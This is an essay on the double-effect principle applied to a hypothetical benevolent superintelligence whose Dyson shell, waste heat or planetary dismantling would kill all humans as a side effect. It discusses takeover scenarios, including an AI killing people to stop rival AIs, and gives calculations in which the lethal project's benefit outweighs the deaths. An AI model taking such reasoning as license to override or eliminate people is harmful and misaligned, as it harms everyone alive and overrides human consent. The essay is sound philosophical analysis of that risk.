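# Human deaths as a side effect of a superintelligence's projects: the proportionality condition of double effect

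## What double effect requires, and the case to be tested

The principle of double effect is a rule in moral philosophy and Catholic moral theology for acts with both a good and a bad result. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a grave harm, even a death, as a side effect of pursuing something good, although causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. A side effect here is a result that the agent foresees but intends neither as an end nor as a means. People reason this way, often without knowing the principle's name, when they excuse an air raid that kills bystanders or a painkiller that may shorten a life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, US Chief Justice William Rehnquist invoked the principle in a 1997 Supreme Court ruling on assisted dying.

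Defenders of the principle hold that a foreseen but unintended harm is permissible only if the good is weighty enough to justify it. This is the proportionality condition. In a hospital or a war, the good and the harm are usually of roughly the same order, and people can weigh them with ordinary judgment. The condition is tested much more severely when the agent is a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) whose project would do an astronomical amount of good but kill everyone alive as a side effect.

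### From Aquinas to the four conditions

The usual account traces the principle to Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century. In *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, an article of his *Summa Theologica*, Aquinas considers someone who kills an attacker while defending himself. Augustine had held that a private person may not do this. Aquinas replies that a single act can have two effects, here saving one's own life and killing the attacker, and that the effect the agent intends determines the act's moral character. So a defender who means only to stay alive does nothing unlawful. A private person may not intend the killing, even to save himself, though a soldier or an officer of the law acting for the common good may. The act also becomes unlawful if the defender uses more violence than he needs, because it is then "out of proportion to the end".

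That second limit is a rule about how much force to use. Aquinas does not weigh lives against each other in the passage, and if he had, he would have weighed one against one. Later theologians put more emphasis on whether a good is large enough to make up for a death. Kaczor (1998) argues in *Double-Effect Reasoning* that the principle changed in character between Aquinas and the later manuals of moral theology.

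A modern wording that philosophers still quote comes from the Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan. According to Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), a person may perform an act that he foresees will have a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold at once:

1. The action in itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
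3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The fourth is the proportionality condition. Connell's (1967) entry for the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, *Double Effect, Principle of*, gives nearly the same list, with some important differences. He adds to the second condition that an agent who can get the good effect without the bad one should do so, which later writers develop into a separate least-harm requirement. His fourth condition requires the good effect to be "sufficiently desirable to compensate" for the bad. Mangan asks for a reason, whereas Connell asks for compensation, which sounds much more like balancing an account. But Connell's advice on how to weigh the effects is looser. He gives more weight to effects on society than to effects on an individual, to certain effects than to probable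 ones, and to moral effects than to material ones.

Aquinas's attacker brought the danger on himself, but the people who would die in a superintelligence's project have attacked nobody, so the step from killing aggressors to killing innocents needs a separate defence. Mangan credits that step to Cardinal Cajetan, who wrote a commentary on Aquinas at the start of the sixteenth century. In Cajetan's example, a judge privately knows that the accused is innocent, but the evidence in court points to guilt. Cajetan held that the judge may condemn the accused, because the death is incidental to the lawful and necessary work of a public office. By the start of the seventeenth century, theologians commonly accepted the indirect killing of innocents in war on similar grounds.

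Weiss (2017) argues that Aquinas's account of innocent life makes it inherently unlawful to foreseeably cause an innocent person's death, whether or not the agent intends it. On that view, no good, however great, would justify a project that foreseeably kills innocent people. A difficulty with the view is that it also forbids most of what armies do.

The theologians who accepted such killings tried to state what makes a reason grave enough. Mangan quotes a 1647 treatise from the Carmelites of Salamanca, which requires a greater necessity when the evil is greater or more certain, when the cause lies closer to it, and when there are fewer ways of preventing it once the act is under way. The treatise adds that a necessity serious enough to excuse permitting hatred or scandal may not be serious enough to excuse homicide. Jean Pierre Gury, whose 1850 textbook contains what Mangan regards as the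 first fully modern treatment of the principle, required a stronger reason the less right the agent has to perform the act. *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness* (Cataldo 2022) reports that the Catholic manuals generally settled on five such standards, including the strength of the agent's obligation to prevent the harm. None of these writers offered a formula. The Salamanca treatise says that more specific general rules are impossible and refers the reader to specialists for particular cases.

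### Two bombers and a dose of morphine

The standard example compares two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby. Even if each will kill the same number of people with the same certainty, most people judge that the first acts wrongly and that the second may be in the right. Double effect explains the difference: the terror bomber's plan depends on the deaths, while the tactical bomber would prefer that no civilians die. McMahan (1994) points out in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that it is virtually impossible to fight a modern war without harming civilians, so someone who cannot distinguish the two bombers morally seems to have to choose between pacifism and condoning terrorism.

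The tactical bomber must still meet the fourth condition, proportionality. Connell, who discusses the same pair of cases, allows a raid on an important military target when a comparatively small number of civilians will die, and forbids it when the number is out of proportion to what the raid achieves. The pilot's intentions can be the same in both raids.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical example. Suppose a doctor gives a patient with kidney stones a dose of morphine that will end his pain and also kill him. Relieving pain is good, the doctor does not want the patient to die, and the death is not the means of relieving the pain, since the morphine would work just as well if the patient survived. The act meets the first three conditions of double effect, but it is still clearly wrong. Although the doctor merely foresaw the death, the act fails the fourth condition, proportionality,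 because temporary pain cannot justify a death.

The same dose seems easier to justify at a deathbed. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists the differences: the patient is terminally ill, the need to relieve the pain is urgent, death is imminent, and the patient or a proxy consents. (Philosophers stipulate that the dose is lethal. Palliative care specialists regard it as a myth that opioids, properly used, hasten death.) Consent is not an amount of benefit, so the entry treats it as separate from proportionality, if proportionality means weighing harms against benefits. Even in the textbook case, then, part of the justification seems to come from outside the four conditions.

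### Absolutist and secular versions

In the Catholic tradition, the ban on intentionally killing an innocent person is absolute. Connell's example is a pregnant woman. Surgeons may remove her womb if it is cancerous, knowing that the fetus will die, but they may not perform an abortion, even if her life is in grave danger and nothing else would save her. No benefit can justify an intended killing, and benefits are weighed against a death only when the death is a side effect. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that the absolute ban cannot extend to side effects. Every choice neglects or damages some good (her example is turning down dinner with friends to work on a paper), so nobody could obey an absolute ban on unintended damage.

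The secular version has no absolute ban on intended killing. McMahan states it as a stronger presumption against an act that harms innocent people as an intended effect than against a comparable act that causes the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Enough justification could in principle permit either kind of killing, but an intended killing needs a great deal and a side-effect killing needs less.

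Suppose, with invented numbers, that a side-effect death needs five lives saved to justify it and an intended death needs five hundred. Eight billion deaths would then require saving forty billion lives if they were a side effect and four trillion if they were intended. A good equivalent to saving a thousand trillion lives exceeds both thresholds, so on a secular view that simply adds up benefits, it would no longer matter whether the agent intended the deaths. An absolutist would still forbid intending them. But that ban does not cover side effects, so for those the absolutist also has only the proportionality condition to rely on.

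### The standard case

In the standard case, a superintelligence wants to do good and sincerely follows double effect, so it will not do what the principle forbids. It can start a project that would support vast numbers of good lives. The project might be a Dyson shell, a hypothetical swarm or shell of collectors around the Sun that captures nearly all its light, which would leave the Earth dark and frozen. Or it might involve taking the Earth apart for building material. Either way, the side effects will kill all of about eight billion humans. The AI would rather these deaths did not happen. To keep things simple at the start, the case also makes the AI certain of both the deaths and the good.

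In a more familiar case, an AI that is indifferent to people might enclose the Sun because it wants the energy for some purpose of its own, and kill everyone as a by-product. Those deaths would also be side effects in the sense defined above, but an indifferent AI would never consult the principle, and a proof that the proportionality condition forbids the project would not slow it down. Double effect is guidance for agents who have good aims and want to know what they may do in pursuit of them, so the standard case concerns an AI that would act on the answer. In one way that makes the standard case worse, because an AI that takes a respected moral principle seriously sounds like a success for its designers, yet it might build the same shell.

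Such an AI has little trouble meeting the first three conditions. Gathering sunlight is not wrong in itself. The AI aims at the lives that its project will support, and the deaths contribute nothing to them, since the project would go just as well around a star with no inhabited planets. Philosophers disagree about how narrowly to define what an agent intends, and on some definitions at least some of the deaths would be more than side effects. If all of them are side effects, whether double effect permits the project depends on the fourth condition, proportionality. By the old theologians' standards, this condition should be at its most demanding here, because the harm is certain, irreversible and as large as any that could befall the people now alive. But even a very demanding condition can be met if there is no limit on the good that can be weighed against the harm. Noia also notes that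 writers disagree about whether the four conditions are sufficient or only necessary. If they are only necessary, the project could meet all four and still be wrong for another reason, such as that nobody consented to it.

The Encyclopedia of Catholic Theology's *Principle of Double Effect* states the fourth condition as a plain comparison in which the bad effect must not outweigh the good one. If this means comparing totals, then eight billion deaths are a terrible but finite loss, and some number of good future lives will exceed it. A large enough project would then meet the condition, and a scrupulous AI would go ahead and kill everyone. One way to avoid that result is to deny that the condition compares totals, as Moschella does. She regards the utilitarian reading as a common misinterpretation. Her example is a runaway trolley that will kill five strangers unless someone diverts it onto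 one. She argues that the numbers seem decisive only because everyone on the tracks is a stranger, and that they are no longer decisive if the one is your eight-year-old daughter. But anyone who denies that the condition compares totals must explain what it does compare, in a way that rules out the standard case without also ruling out the tactical bomber. Much of the difficulty is that "proportionate" covers several separate matters: which deaths the condition governs, how much of the good the AI would lose by sparing people, which kinds of benefit may count in favour of killing at all, how benefits to different people add up against those deaths, and how far a certain death outweighs a good that is only probable.

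## Which human deaths would be side effects

Writers on AI risk often call human extinction a side effect. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes the usual worry in earlier work as "the AI killing humans as a side-effect of pursuing some other goal". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rests partly on a similar premise. According to a review in The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the premise is that a superintelligence will almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect.

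When these writers call human deaths a side effect, they mean roughly that the AI would have nothing against people. Under double effect, though, the deaths are a means if the AI needs people dead, or needs something it can get only by killing them, even if it bears them no ill will. The proportionality condition applies to side effects, so it matters which deaths are side effects. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an indifferent AI, but the physics is the same when the builder means well, so their account of how people would die also applies to the standard case.

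Writers on the subject describe five main ways a resource-gathering AI could kill everyone. It could darken the Earth with a Dyson shell, overheat it with waste heat, take it apart, use living things as fuel or material, or kill people to stop them from interfering.

To tell whether deaths would be a side effect, it helps to ask whether the project would go any worse if everyone survived, and what the AI would do about survivors. A tactical bomber who learns that the civilians near the factory escaped has lost nothing and does not go back for them, but a terror bomber has to try again because his plan requires civilian deaths.

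### Darkness and heat

A Dyson shell kills people by taking their sunlight. The Sun gives off about 3.85 × 10²⁶ watts, according to *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021), and almost all life on Earth depends on the tiny fraction that reaches it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that the biosphere will freeze over once an AI encloses the Sun in a Dyson sphere or takes it apart. Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that an AI will want the whole Sun if one more unit of energy always lets it do a little better by its own lights. The well-meaning AI of the standard case meets that condition too, because more energy always supports more good lives.

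Whether the Earth would freeze depends on the design of the solar collectors. They turn only part of the light into power and give off the rest as infrared, and the power also becomes heat once machines use it. According to *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page of the book's online supplement, the infrared from the panels would cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully. Peters (2025) modelled the effect on the Earth's temperature in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*. As Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports, a complete swarm outside the Earth's orbit would trap heat and warm the planet by 140 K. A small sphere inside the orbit would either run too hot to work well or take too much of the Earth's light. So people would die of cold and hunger under some designs and of heat under others.

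Deaths from the shell would be side effects, because they would not help the project under any of these designs. Peters also describes a partial sphere, at a little over twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, that would collect 4% of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3 K. Its panels would make electricity in the same way as those of a lethal shell, but everyone would still be alive. If a full shell were built and a few thousand people survived in bunkers with nuclear reactors, the AI would have no reason to kill them.

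Waste heat could kill people without anything in the sky. Machines turn the energy they use into heat, and a planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A planet radiates more only when it is hotter, with the power rising as the fourth power of the absolute temperature. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive the warming from this balance:

ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

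Here T₀ is the average surface temperature without the machines, ΔT is the warming, Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, and A is the fraction of sunlight that the planet reflects, about 0.3 for the Earth. Q is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 watts of extra heating from greenhouse gases. By the formula, an average warming of 10 K would require a Q of about 35 watts per square metre, nearly 900 times today's value.

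Exponential growth covers a factor of 900 fairly quickly. If energy use grows at 1% a year, Balbi and Lingam expect habitable conditions to end within about 1,000 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) summarises Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith's calculation of when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. They get 67 years if energy use grows at 15% a year, the recent rate for AI's electricity demand. That demand is growing from a small base, about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and the rate may not last, but a superintelligence in a hurry could well increase its energy use faster.

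Better engineering does not help much. If machines gave off a tenth as much heat for the same work, growth at 1% a year would cancel the improvement in about 230 years, and growth at 15% would cancel it in about 15. Clean energy does not solve the problem either, since fusion plants give off heat just as coal plants do. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, but they are darker than the land they cover, so the planet reflects less light and warms a little.

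Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks the by-products of rapid industrialisation are a more plausible and much more important danger than the Dyson sphere. The book's supplement suggests that the AI could boil off the oceans to cool its computers. It would intend the boiling, which removes the heat, but not the deaths that follow, because the computers would run just as cool if everyone lived. Often the heat itself would be an unwanted by-product, and the deaths would be by-products of the heat.

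### Using the planet and the life on it

The Earth is also a source of raw material. According to the supplement, an AI could turn the planet's matter into probes and send them to other stars, and leaving that matter unused would delay the AI while distant galaxies moved out of reach.

Taking a planet apart means lifting all its matter against its own gravity. For the Earth, this takes on the order of 10³² joules, according to *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015). The Sun gives off that much energy in a matter of days, but the sunlight that falls on the Earth would take roughly 18 million years to supply it. An AI would therefore need enormous collectors in space, or another energy source on a similar scale, before it could dismantle the planet. By then it would probably have darkened or overheated the surface, so few people might still be alive when the ground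 was removed.

Anyone still alive would die because the AI removed the ground and the air. These deaths would also be side effects, because the AI's aim would be to get iron and silicon, and it would get the same amount if everyone had moved to Mars the year before.

The deaths are harder to classify if the AI uses living things as fuel. Soares quotes Yudkowsky's old line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else", and adds that plants and animals store a good deal of energy. His rough estimate, which he did not recheck, is that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on that square metre. He says an AI that is indifferent to the biosphere will harvest both it and the Sun, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than harvesting it takes. In *Transcript*, a question-and-answer session with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky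 similarly says that burning what is readily accessible on the surface would let the AI start colonising the universe slightly earlier.

The gain is very small. Even if the whole surface released as much energy per square metre as Soares's example, the biosphere would hold less energy than the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second. Christiano calls the resulting speed-up a rounding error. Human bodies hold only a tiny part of that energy. They would also provide very little material, since eight billion people at 60 kilograms each make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass.

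Under double effect, it matters which living things the AI burns, however little it gains. If it burns forests and crops for fuel, people starve, but their deaths are side effects because its plan doesn't depend on anyone starving. If it burns people's bodies for fuel, its plan does depend on doing something to them that kills them.

### Killing people to stop them from interfering

Soares gives another reason, unrelated to energy, why an AI might kill everyone. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might rival the first. He thinks disassembling people would be easier than monitoring all of them well enough to catch every attempt.

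Christiano agrees that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but thinks a very powerful AI would not need to. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being seriously inconvenienced by humanity. Another commenter adds that providing several superintelligent police officers per person would take few resources compared with feeding the people.

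Whoever is right in that dispute, these deaths are not side effects, because the AI kills people to make them unable to act. If some survived, it would have to hunt them down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a smaller example. Someone who kills a person merely for plotting to kill him kills intentionally, unlike Aquinas's defender. Double effect rules out that killing, and most of the eight billion people the AI would kill are not even plotting against it.

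An AI can also have mixed motives. Suppose it builds the shell for energy but also counts on the darkness to get rid of possible rivals. One test of whether it intends the deaths is what it would do if people could survive the darkness and build rival AIs. The deaths are a convenient side effect if it would carry on with the shell and guard against those people in some other way, but they are intended if it would look for another way to kill them. Building the same shell could therefore be permissible for one AI and forbidden to another, and an observer could not tell which from the shell alone.

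### The problem of closeness

An AI that burns human bodies for fuel could excuse the deaths as a side effect. It could say that it intends only to obtain carbon and hydrogen, that it would prefer the people to survive, and that their deaths contribute nothing to the fire.

The excuse sounds absurd, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms are so closely tied to an agent's chosen means that it seems he must intend them, even if he has no use for the harm itself. In Philippa Foot's 1967 example, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave while water rises behind him, and the explorers trapped inside could blast him out with a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they meant only to blow him into small pieces and merely foresaw that he would die.

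Catholic moralists face the same difficulty when they contrast an abortion that saves the mother with the removal of her cancerous womb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics find it hard to see why the death of the fetus is not a regretted side effect in both operations, and equally hard to see why it is not part of the means in both.

If we define intention narrowly, so that an agent intends only what is strictly useful to him, the AI's excuse succeeds. But then even the AI that kills potential rivals could plead that it needed them only to be inactive and that their deaths were an unfortunate extra, so the rule would forbid almost nothing. If we define intention broadly enough to include whatever is certain to follow from the means, the shell counts as intended killing. But so does a tactical air raid whose pilot is certain that civilians will die, and double effect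 loses its distinction between intended and foreseen deaths.

A more promising line falls between these two. Taking a living body apart atom by atom is itself killing the person, and nothing could intervene to save them. Darkness kills through failed harvests and cold, so a shelter or a lamp could in principle prevent the deaths. By this measure, the AI intends the deaths of people whose bodies it burns, but not the deaths that follow from the shell, the heat or the loss of the ground. This seems the most natural way to sort the cases, but philosophers have not agreed on it or any other measure, and according to the encyclopedia, no clear resolution has emerged.

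### Direct and indirect agency

The philosopher Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem in 1989 by asking whether the agent intends the victims' involvement instead of whether he intends their deaths. In what Quinn calls direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they come to harm at least partly because of it. In indirect agency, the agent does not intend to involve them in this way, or the involvement he intends does not contribute to their harm. Direct agency does not require the harm itself to be useful, or even closely connected with what is useful.

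On this account, an AI that kills people by using their bodies has no excuse even if it does not intend their deaths, because it intends the use that kills them. Likewise, an AI that kills potential rivals intends to make them unable to act, and they die because it does so. In the shell and waste-heat cases, the AI intends nothing for the people who die, so its agency is indirect.

| What the AI does | What it wants | Does it intend the deaths? | Quinn's classification |
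|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a Dyson shell | Sunlight | No | Indirect |
| Overheats the Earth | Work from its machines | No | Indirect |
| Takes the Earth apart | Rock and metal | No | Indirect, unless it moves people out of the way |
| Burns forests and crops | Stored energy | No | Indirect |
| Burns human bodies | Stored energy or atoms | Depends on the measure of closeness | Direct |
| Kills people to prevent interference | People unable to act | Yes, except on the narrowest definition | Direct |

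Quinn's distinction and the test of intention conflict most awkwardly over the dismantling of the planet. Suppose that the AI moves people off a continent before mining it, and they die where it puts them. It does not need them to die, and moving them is not the same as killing them, so on almost any measure of closeness it does not intend their deaths. But Quinn would have to call this direct agency, since the AI moves people because doing so serves its purpose, and the move kills them. If it had dug up the continent with the people still on it, it would have intended nothing for them, and the agency would be indirect. It seems odd that an AI should need less justification for ignoring people than for evacuating them badly. A defender of Quinn could reply that ignoring them is wrong on other grounds, for example because the AI could easily have done less harm.

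Direct agency is also not always wrong. We admire a soldier who deliberately uses his own body to protect his comrades by throwing himself on a grenade. Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else shoved him onto it, we would certainly say that person intended the harm to him as a means. Like McMahan's secular version, Quinn's sets no absolute ban and only requires more benefit to offset the harm, so even burning human bodies would be judged by weighing the benefits against the deaths.

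### How disapproval affects the sorting

People's judgements about what somebody intended may depend on whether the result is good or bad. In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. In the other, the programme will increase profits and also help the environment. In both, the chairman answers that he cares only about profit and approves the programme. Of the people who read about harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about help said that he helped it intentionally.

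The chairman's attitude is the same in both stories, and by the definition used here both effects are side effects. People seem to judge the stories differently because of what they think of the result. Gilbert Harman had noticed this pattern in 1976, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a trolley. Many people say that a bystander who diverts a trolley from five workers onto one merely foresees the one worker's death. If he diverts it to save a rare wildflower, they are more likely to say that he intended the death, although he causes it in the same way.

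This is a problem for double effect, in which we are supposed to establish whether the agent intended a death and then use the answer to judge the act. If people judge the act first and base what they call intended on that judgment, the argument is circular.

Knobe's chairman is a lot like the indifferent AI, and if ordinary speakers treated them alike, most would say that an AI that froze the Earth while gathering energy had killed everyone intentionally. That is a good reason not to classify deaths as intended or as side effects by what sounds right. The two questions about survivors are more reliable because their answers don't depend on whether anyone approves. For example, a Dyson shell collects the same power whether people live or die, however much we dislike the shell.

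The bias does more damage where no such fact settles the matter, as with the burning of bodies. There the answer depends on how close is too close, and someone who already condemns the act will tend to find it close enough. An AI convinced that its project is worth the deaths might make the opposite error and, if its judgments work like ours, be too ready to call them side effects. The huge benefit would then count twice, once in classifying the deaths and again in weighing them.

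Deaths from darkness, heat, the removal of the ground and the loss of forests and crops count as side effects on nearly any account of intention that permits the tactical bomber to act, so the proportionality condition applies to them. An absolutist rules out killing people to prevent interference before considering proportionality, and also rules out burning their bodies if that counts as intended killing. An AI that follows double effect could give up both with little loss to its projects. It could guard against rivals without killing anyone, and it could leave living bodies alone and collect their atoms, if it wanted them at all, after the people had died of cold. It would still build the shell, and the same eight billion people would die, all of them as a side effect.

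## How much good would be lost by sparing humanity

The AI in the standard case does not need anyone to die, so it might be able to build its project in a way that leaves everyone alive. If it can, the good to weigh against eight billion deaths is only the difference between the lethal version of the project and the best harmless one. That difference is a tiny fraction of the project's total good, because the Earth receives so little of the Sun's light. It can still amount to far more than eight billion lives, depending on which harmless version the AI could have chosen.

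### Accepting a cost to avoid the deaths

Connell already held that an agent who can get the good effect without the bad one should do so. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer asked for more in his 1977 book *Just and Unjust Wars*. In his view, soldiers must not only avoid aiming at civilians but also try to kill as few of them as they can, even at some risk to themselves. For example, a pilot who could bomb a factory more accurately by flying lower may have to do so, even though it is more dangerous for him. Connell's and Walzer's demands together make up the least-harm requirement.

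How much the agent must give up to spare bystanders is harder to say. McMahan (2016), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, describes soldiers who can save 100 civilians in two ways. The first has a 99% chance of success and harms no bystanders, but kills ten of the enemy soldiers who are unjustly threatening the civilians. The second is certain to succeed but kills two innocent bystanders as a side effect. McMahan thinks the first way is better, but he does not think soldiers must always spare bystanders. If their options were to save the 100 for certain and kill one bystander, or to have an 80% chance of saving them and kill nobody, he would not accuse soldiers who chose certainty of causing unnecessary harm.

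In expected lives, the soldiers in the first example give up one life to spare two bystanders, while those in the second would have to give up twenty to spare one. McMahan concludes that the requirement must depend on such trade-offs.

The AI's position differs somewhat from the pilot's, because the pilot risks his own safety, while an AI that leaves some sunlight for the Earth gives up good it would have done for others. We admire people who take risks to protect bystanders, but a lifeboat captain who leaves some passengers in the water cannot say that he made the sacrifice himself. It is doubtful whether the AI's future beneficiaries are much like those passengers, since they do not exist yet, and some philosophers think that merely possible people have no claim on anyone.

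### Comparing the project with its alternatives

Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, builds a similar idea into proportionality itself. Suppose a war would achieve its aims at a price that is not excessive, but diplomacy would achieve them too. The war passes a simple test of proportionality, because its benefits are large enough for its harms. It fails a comparative test, because it causes more destruction than diplomacy for no more benefit. Hurka adds that it also fails if it would achieve only slightly more than diplomacy, since it then imposes significant extra harm for an insignificant extra benefit. (McMahan treats the comparison with alternatives as a matter of necessity, separate from proportionality, but a project that fails it is wrong on either scheme.)

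Hurka's test compares the war and each alternative with a baseline of doing nothing. We work out the relevant goods and evils of each, and accept the war only if its net result is better than that of every alternative. We judge an alternative by what it is likely to achieve, and count among its evils anything that gets worse if it fails. Otherwise no war could ever pass the test, because, as Walzer pointed out, there is always another diplomatic note to send. The alternatives must also pursue the same cause. Hurka says that the Gulf War would have been disproportionate if there had been a less destructive way of driving Iraq out of Kuwait, but that it would not have been disproportionate merely because the money would have done more good as aid to Africa.

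In the standard case, the cause is to support good lives, so the relevant alternatives are projects that support nearly as many lives without killing anyone. The marginal benefit is

M = G(lethal) − G(sparing)

where G(lethal) is the good that the AI achieves by going ahead regardless, and G(sparing) is the good that it achieves with the best project that leaves people alive. The AI can set only M against the deaths. G(sparing) includes the lives of humanity's descendants and anything that they achieve. The remaining years of the eight billion themselves belong on the other side of the scales, as part of the harm of killing them, because we would otherwise count the same loss twice.

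An AI also cannot add to a project's benefits by meeting a need that the project created. McMahan imagines soldiers who can save 100 civilians but would kill 20 bystanders as a side effect, and he stipulates that each such death is justified only if at least five people are saved. If the soldiers intervene, ten of them will die unless they defend themselves in a way that kills two more bystanders. McMahan does not count these ten among the people saved, which would bring the total to 110 saved and 22 killed, because they would have been in no danger if they had stayed away. The soldiers would therefore be killing 22 people to save 100, which is fewer than five saved per death.

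Similarly, an AI might use all the power from its first solar collectors to run digital people, and then argue that it has to take the Earth's sunlight to keep them alive. By McMahan's reasoning, it should have counted the eight billion deaths when it decided to create those people. He makes an exception for soldiers who meet a danger they could not have foreseen, because they can only choose between the options they have now. But a superintelligence could rarely claim that it had not foreseen the problem.

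### The Earth's share of the sunlight

The obvious harmless project is a shell that lets the Earth keep its sunlight. The Earth catches a disc of light with the planet's own radius R, about 6,400 kilometres. By the time it gets here, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere whose radius d is about 150 million kilometres. The Earth's share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

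To turn this share into lives, we need to know how many people a star can support. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives two estimates. The cautious one is about 10¹⁰ biological humans around an average star. The other is for digital people, whose minds run as software on computers. Bostrom cites an estimate that a star could power 10⁴² operations per second and a typical estimate that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer, which gives about 10²⁵ minds per star.

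On the cautious estimate, the Earth's sunlight is worth 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ lives, or about 4.5. Killing eight billion people to make room for four or five others would be clearly disproportionate.

But this sum somewhat understates what the AI would gain. The Earth supports eight billion people on the sunlight that reaches it, so an estimate of ten billion for a whole star assumes that nearly all the starlight is wasted. Bostrom offers it only as an especially conservative estimate. If people elsewhere used sunlight as well as people on Earth do, the same amount of light would support about eight billion of them, and the AI would gain one new person for each person it killed. That is still far below the five-to-one ratio that McMahan stipulates for soldiers.

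At the digital figure of 10²⁵ lives for the whole shell, the Earth's sunlight is worth 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10²⁵ = 4.5 × 10¹⁵ lives. This is the lethal shell's benefit over a shell that spares the Earth, and it is about two billion times smaller than the benefit of the whole shell. If the project covered many stars, the factor would be larger still, because the AI would be giving up only a small part of one star's light. Even so, 4.5 × 10¹⁵ lives is about 560,000 for each person now alive, so the lives gained would vastly outnumber the deaths.

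Hurka dismisses the insignificant extra benefits of a war, but a loss of 4.5 parts in ten billion is not necessarily insignificant, because a tiny share of a huge total can still be large. The children in the next village matter no less because a charity has already vaccinated two billion others. If we compare the extra deaths with the extra lives, as McMahan's examples suggest we should, the size of the whole project is irrelevant.

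The fraction would matter if each additional life added less value once there were already very many. Bostrom considers a view of this kind, on which part of the good is diversity, which grows more slowly as the population rises. He thinks his conclusion still holds as long as some significant part of the good doesn't slow down in this way.

### The price of delay

Sparing people could also delay an AI's project, since it might stop to ask for consent or to move people somewhere safe. *Astronomical Waste* is mainly about the loss from starting late, which occurs because stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has 10¹³ stars. At the digital figure, a civilisation that had settled it could support about 10³⁸ lives each century, so each second of delay loses about 10²⁹ lives. At the cautious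 figure, each second loses over 10¹³.

Dividing eight billion by these rates gives the delay that would lose as many lives as the AI would save by waiting. At the cautious rate of 10²³ lives a century, or about 3 × 10¹³ a second, the delay is about a quarter of a millisecond. (Some writers quote that rate as 10¹⁴ lives a second, which would make the delay 80 microseconds.) At the digital rate, the delay is about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds, in which light travels about a quarter of the way across a hydrogen atom.

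Numbers this large are hard to picture accurately. One comparison likens 10²⁹ lives to two Earths with everyone who has ever lived, about 100 billion people, on each square centimetre. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so two Earths would hold ten times too many people, and a fifth of one Earth would be enough.

These figures create what we could call the astronomical sacrifice dilemma. People who care about the far future have usually had good reason to keep the present generation alive, since future people would descend from it. An AI that can run digital minds, or raise children from stored embryos, no longer needs the present generation for that purpose. It then has to choose between losing a vast number of possible lives and killing everyone now alive without their consent, because no one can give consent in a tenth of an attosecond. The dilemma would arise even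 if the AI had no flaws and had exactly the values its makers wanted.

One reply is that the same reasoning would justify further sacrifices. The beings who replaced us might stand in the way of a still larger project, and an AI that always gave up the present for a greater future would never reach any of those futures. A defender could answer that the reachable universe is finite, so there is a largest project, and that long and happy ages might pass between sacrifices. That answers the objection about the total amount of good, but it would not comfort those alive at the next sacrifice.

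The loss from delay looks much smaller as a share of everything within reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, proposes the name "affectable universe" for the region we could in principle still influence by acting now. On the standard model of cosmology, it is a sphere about 16.5 billion light years in radius. It contains less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe, and it keeps shrinking because the expansion of space carries galaxies out of reach. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, estimates that humanity's potential falls by about one part in five billion each year, and holds that this relative loss is what matters.

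Ord is arguing against haste. If a year of extra care reduced the risk of losing everything by just one part in a billion, it would be worth five times what it cost. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion, although his paper seems at first to recommend the greatest possible hurry. He calculates that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. (An existential risk is one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects.)

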